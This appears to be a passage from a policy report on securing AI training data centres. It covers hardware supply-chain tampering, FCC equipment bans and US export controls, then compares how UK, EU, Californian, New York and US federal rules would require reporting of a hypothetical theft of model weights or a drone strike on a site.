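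A Justice Department rule restricts some employment by nationality and residence. It protects sensitive data about Americans and the government, which a training set might contain, but not model weights as such. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises companies to check whether employees, vendors or investors could give countries of concern access to the protected data.

### From the factory to the rack

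A server passes through many companies before it reaches a data hall, and some give an attacker a chance to alter it.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | A hidden function in the circuits | Very little without the maker's help |
| Board assembly | An extra or substituted part | Compare X-rays of sample boards with the design |
| Firmware | Malicious code that the maker signs unknowingly | Have outside experts review the code |
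| Shipping and storage | Someone opens the crate | Inspect seals and compare parts with a signed list |
| Repair | A technician fits an altered spare | Test spares like new equipment and escort the technician |

The signed list of parts records the equipment's provenance, meaning where it came from and who handled it. The manufacturer records each component's serial number and signs the list. When the server arrives, software compares the serial numbers in the machine with the list and reports any differences. It can also compare the firmware's fingerprint with the one the manufacturer published. These checks can catch a swapped part, but not a flaw that was already there when the manufacturer signed the list.

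An operator can find more by taking servers apart, but only in the servers it opens. A campus with 140,000 chips, eight to a server, has 17,500 servers. If an attacker altered 1 per cent of them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered server. If the attacker altered only one server, the chance would be 1.7 per cent (300 in 17,500). Sampling is therefore a good way to find a bad batch, but it would probably miss an attack that targeted only a few servers.

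There is good evidence of tampering and fraud. Leaked documents published in 2014 described the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and installing surveillance tools. In 2024 an American court sent a dealer to prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment, some of which reached the US military. The evidence for spy chips added in factories is much weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had put them on Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

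Developers can ask manufacturers for more evidence, but have few alternatives if they refuse. Nvidia sells most of the accelerators, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory they use. When chips are scarce, a supplier can sell them to another customer instead. Switching to another chip also means adapting the training software. Google and Amazon have more control because they design their own accelerators, though they still depend on outside factories.

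Buyers can gain some influence by acting together. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, runs a scheme in which approved experts review a product's firmware once and share a summary with all its customers.

A large operator has more choice when buying pumps and cameras than when buying chips. WilmerHale recommends that operators check which countries power, cooling, control, security and network equipment comes from, who owns the vendor, and who updates and services the equipment before they buy it. A pump made in Ohio could still receive software updates from a company in a hostile country.

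### Equipment bans

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that American security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Virtually every electronic product needs FCC approval because it emits some radio energy, and products on the list can't get that approval. The list started with particular companies, but since December 2025 it has also covered whole categories of foreign-made goods. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that lawyers widely see these categories as aimed at China, although they apply to every foreign country.

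| Equipment at a training site | Can new models get approval? |
|---|---|
| Huawei or ZTE network switches | No |
| Another company's switches with a Huawei processor | No, since 13 October 2026 |
| Hikvision or Dahua cameras for guarding critical infrastructure | No |
| Foreign-made routers | Yes, unless meant mainly for homes |
| Foreign-made inverters, which turn battery or solar power into mains power | Generally not, if they can feed the grid and accept a data connection |
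| Foreign-made drones and mobile security robots | Generally not |
| AI servers made in Taiwan | Yes, unless another entry applies |

The list therefore does little about the most valuable equipment in the building, and its limits on cameras and inverters have little to do with protecting a model. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) takes its definition of critical infrastructure for the camera ban from the 2001 statute on "incapacity or destruction". A developer that trains only its own models could argue that its campus doesn't qualify, even though a compromised camera could let a spy see when the guards change.

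Inverters that can't feed the public grid are exempt. The FCC (2026) quotes the Department of War's reasoning that problems with them have only "local impacts". That makes sense for the grid, but a local power failure can stop an entire training run.

The ban on components applies only to new approvals. Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC used it in October to block two products containing chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Wiley Rein adds that manufacturers have no single list of the companies whose parts they must avoid, because the ban extends to subsidiaries.

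An operator can generally keep equipment it has already installed. But a separate 2018 law bars federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses equipment from Huawei, ZTE or certain other Chinese companies as an essential part of its systems, even in work unrelated to the contract. A developer with one federal customer may therefore have to remove such equipment from its commercial training campus.

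The FCC mainly checks products, through approved laboratories and certification bodies, and doesn't inspect data halls. The Commerce Department has broader powers over technology from rival states and has considered rules for data centres, but had not finalised any by June, according to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026). Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's recent rules raise serious questions about the purpose of the Commerce office responsible for regulating such technology.

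### Export controls on sites abroad

American export controls can impose security conditions on commercial data centres abroad that no general law imposes on those in the United States. Companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to the licence.

In 2024 BIS created a validated end-user programme for data centres. An operator that passes a review can receive approved chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator must describe its physical and cyber security, owners, suppliers and customers, and allow American officials to inspect the site. Officials from several departments decide on the application. The programme excludes sites in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

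The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, divided the world into three groups of countries and would have limited how many chips most of them could receive. Operators that wanted more chips would have had to meet FedRAMP's "High" cyber security standard, protect their sites, vet staff and avoid suppliers from embargoed countries. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

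The administration has since negotiated terms for individual projects in the Gulf. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The Commerce Department did not publish the detailed terms with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the conditions are meant to protect model weights as well as to stop the chips from reaching China.

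BIS must check compliance, but it has only about a dozen export control officers abroad. Much of the work falls to the companies that sell the chips or rent them out. PYMNTS, summarising an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that a customer's written assurance may not be enough if other facts look suspicious. An exporter might have to examine who finances a project and how the operator divides computing time among its customers.

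Finding out who uses chips is also harder than counting them. A Chinese company could rent a cluster in another country and train a model there without moving any hardware. According to PYMNTS, a bill before Congress in June would have given regulators more power over such remote access. If it became law, an operator abroad might have to check each customer's identity as carefully as it now checks the destination of a shipment.

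## Reporting one attack under several laws

Suppose an American developer trains one model at three linked sites in Britain, Germany and California. It rents the British site from a property company and installs its own chips there. It owns the other two sites and is their only user. It manages its European security from Germany. It already sells access to older models in the EU and plans to release the new model there too.

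An intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to copy a checkpoint from storage in Britain, sends it over the private link to Germany, and transfers it out over the internet from there. The chips keep running throughout. Three weeks later, the developer's security team in California notices the transfers in the network logs.

The British Bill, New York's RAISE Act and the American federal reporting rule are not yet in force in early December 2026. To compare the laws, we assume they all apply by the time of the attack.

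### Britain: the landlord reports, but the developer knows

Under the Bill as DSIT introduced it, a data centre operator must report an incident that has, or could have had, a significant impact on the systems behind its service, a significant impact on the continuity of that service, or any other significant impact in the United Kingdom. The theft doesn't affect the power or cooling, so only the third trigger fits. Ofcom could argue that losing a frontier model to a foreign state is a significant impact on the country. Ministers could settle the question by including the theft of model weights when they define a significant impact in secondary legislation.

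However, the operator is the property company, which has to report an incident only once it is aware of it. The developer has no duties under the data centre rules, so unless it tells its landlord about the theft, nobody has to tell Ofcom.

If the landlord does find out, it has 24 hours to send Ofcom its name, the service affected and brief details. Within 72 hours of finding out, it has to add what it knows about the timing, nature and impact of the incident, including any impact abroad. The NCSC gets a copy of both reports. Business Quarter names the Information Commissioner as the recipient, but the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) states that this applies to digital and managed service providers, while data centres report to Ofcom.

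The difference would matter if a cloud company owned the chips in the British halls. That company would report to the Information Commission, and the Bill requires such companies to consider whether an incident has compromised the confidentiality of their users' data. The theft would clearly have compromised it.

### The EU: two reports from the same developer

NIS2 covers the theft more clearly, provided that selling access to its models makes the developer a cloud provider. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, a company must report the theft of its own trade secrets even if no service stops. The developer reports to the German cyber security agency, the BSI, because it manages its European security from Germany.

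The developer sends an early warning within 24 hours, saying whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the attack might affect other countries. Within 72 hours it adds a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces that could help others recognise the intruder. It sends a final report, with the likely cause and the remedies, within a month of the 72-hour notification. If the attack is still under way then, the developer sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

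If the group had put its training work into a separate company that counted only as a research organisation, the implementing regulation would not apply to that company. The company would have to use the directive's general test, which covers severe disruption, financial loss to the company or considerable damage to others. The theft of a model would probably count as a financial loss, but the company would have more room to argue that it did not have to report the theft.

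The AI Act adds a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these by their results, such as deaths, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention stolen weights. But a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. The report covers the dates, the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

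A developer that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that a theft is not a serious incident until someone uses the model to do harm. By then, the AI Office would have lost its chance to warn anyone.

### California and New York: no report until someone is hurt

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody has been hurt in this case, so the developer doesn't have to report it under the law, even though its headquarters and one of its sites are in the state. The duty could arise a year later if the thief used the model in an attack that injured someone.

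The developer would then have 15 days from discovering the incident to give California's Office of Emergency Services its date, the reasons it qualifies and a plain description of what happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and reports go to the Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature first passed made the theft of weights reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act largely follows California's definition, so this theft probably falls outside it too.

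### The American federal rule is not final

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. These duties can't begin until CISA issues a final rule. It published a draft in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. By early December there was no news of its publication.

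Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The developer could report the theft voluntarily, using a form that CISA expanded in November with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider.

The draft rule covers organisations in the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, and some others whatever their size. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks estimates that it covers 316,000 organisations (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *US*). About 72,000 of them are defence contractors and subcontractors.

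The draft would probably cover the developer, because the developer is a large company that sells IT services. The draft applies to the company as a whole, so it doesn't matter that the training sites serve no customers. Reportable incidents include a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems, which describes the theft well. The developer would have to explain how the intruder got in, which systems were affected and what defences were in place, and keep its logs and other evidence for two years.

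Two other federal duties depend on the developer's business. If its shares trade on an American exchange, it has to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. If it is a federal contractor, it will have to file another 72-hour report under forthcoming rules, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026). Those rules will cover only breaches involving sensitive government information, which a commercial checkpoint would not normally contain.

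### If a drone strikes instead

In a variant of the previous case, a drone destroys a site's substation and stops the computers, but nothing is stolen. The table shows how each law applies to such a strike on a site in the territory that law covers.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadlines | Theft, no disruption | Drone strike, no theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Bill | Data centre operator to Ofcom, with a copy to the NCSC | 24 and 72 hours | Only if the landlord knows and the impact counts as significant | Yes |
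| NIS2 | Developer to the BSI | 24 hours, 72 hours and a month | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act and Code | Developer to the AI Office | 5 days for stolen weights | Yes, if it signed the Code | No |
| SB 53 | Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No, unless someone is hurt | No |
| RAISE Act | Developer to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not, unless someone is hurt | No |
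| CIRCIA draft | Covered company to CISA | 72 hours | Probably | Unclear |

The British landlord now notices the incident at once and has a clear duty to report it. The UK government says the continuity trigger is meant to capture disruptions even when they don't directly affect network systems. In Germany, repairs to the substation would probably cost more than €500,000, which is enough to make the incident significant under the implementing regulation. If the developer rented the German site, its landlord would have to report the outage whatever it cost.

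The AI laws would not apply to the strike, even if it killed people, because the model played no part in the harm. It is less clear whether CIRCIA would apply. Its draft rule covers incidents that make systems unavailable, as a strike does, but its definitions are about cyber incidents. An operator in California would call the police and the FBI first, and might never have to report to CISA.

### The order in which reports fall due

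In the theft case, the developer's deadlines run from the moment it is reasonably sure what happened.

| Time since the developer confirmed the theft | What it has to send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Early warning to the BSI |
| 72 hours | Full notification to the BSI, and a report to CISA if the final rule matches the draft |
| 5 days | First report to the AI Office |
| About 33 days | Final or progress report to the BSI, and the first update to the AI Office |
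| 60 days after resolving the incident | Final report to the AI Office |

The landlord's deadlines under British law would start only when it learned of the theft. A listed developer would have four business days to report from when it decided that the loss was material, and that decision might take longer than confirming that a file had been taken.

The deadlines are similar enough that one team could meet them all from a single record of events. Deciding which incidents must be reported is harder. Suppose an egress limit had stopped the transfer after a tenth of the checkpoint had left. The British rule on near misses could still apply, and so could the EU regulation, which covers incidents capable of causing the theft of trade secrets. SB 53 would not apply, because it requires an actual injury. The developer could therefore lawfully report the attempt in Germany without reporting it in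 California.

### When each company knows half the facts

Only the developer can tell which checkpoint was stolen and whether the copy was encrypted. The property company has the door records and camera footage that might show whether someone inside the building helped. A report from either alone would be incomplete. The Bill requires the operator to report only what it knows, so Ofcom could receive an accurate report that leaves out the stolen model.

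The lease could require each company to preserve its logs and to tell the other about a suspected breach within, say, 12 hours. The developer might resist, since early news of the theft could leak through its landlord. The lease could reduce that risk by letting the developer notify Ofcom directly, before the landlord reports, provided Ofcom agreed to accept both reports.

The rules on notifying customers fit this case badly. After sending its full report, a British data centre operator has to identify the customers that the incident has probably harmed and tell them why it thinks so. Here the customer is the developer, so the operator would be telling it about the theft of its own model. NIS2 requires a notice to customers only when the incident is likely to affect the service they receive, and the developer's existing services still work.

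### Secrecy and protection for the reports

A security agency might ask the developer not to disclose an attack while it watches the intruder. Confidential reports to regulators cause less difficulty than public disclosures, and in Britain the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, receives a copy anyway. American securities rules let the attorney general delay a public disclosure that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. But an American agency can't suspend the developer's duty to warn the BSI within 24 hours, so the agencies would have to agree on what the BSI may pass on.

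Developers also worry that their reports could be made public or used against them. CIRCIA will exempt reports from freedom of information requests and limit their use as evidence against the company. Balonis points out that this protection doesn't cover the underlying incident or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, and under NIS2, reporting an incident doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. None of these rules controls how courts in other jurisdictions treat the same facts, so a developer's lawyers will probably keep the first reports short.

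The British Bill lets the authorities share details with other regulated companies and foreign authorities, but they must leave out confidential information and anything that could harm a regulated company's security or commercial interests. When Ofcom or the NCSC informs the public, the Bill protects only security interests. According to Telecompaper, the government also promised in October to share details abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The NCSC could still warn both Germany and the United States about this intruder.

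### Would a single report help?

Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus, ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, would run a single entry point for reports under NIS2, data protection law, the CER Directive and the rules on financial companies and digital identity. This would help a bank that has to report the same attack under three of those laws.

The entry point would help the developer much less, because the November 2025 proposal does not include the AI Act and the developer would still have to report separately to the AI Office. If the checkpoint contained personal data, the developer might avoid a separate report to a data protection authority. Adding the AI Act's reports would be a simple improvement, because the BSI and the AI Office need many of the same facts. The entry point would also collect details of unrepaired weaknesses from across Europe, which would make it a target for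 the same spies.

American plans focus on overlaps between federal agencies. Participants in a panel of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, again complained that one incident at a utility can require several reports with different deadlines and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. A council led by the Department of Homeland Security is meant to bring the federal rules closer together. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

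Mascellino notes that many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other rules. The effect on the theft case depends on what CISA cuts. A frontier developer would still have to report the theft if CISA dropped the smaller companies, but not if CISA limited reports to incidents that disrupt a service. No general American law would then require a privately owned developer to tell the government that someone had stolen its model.
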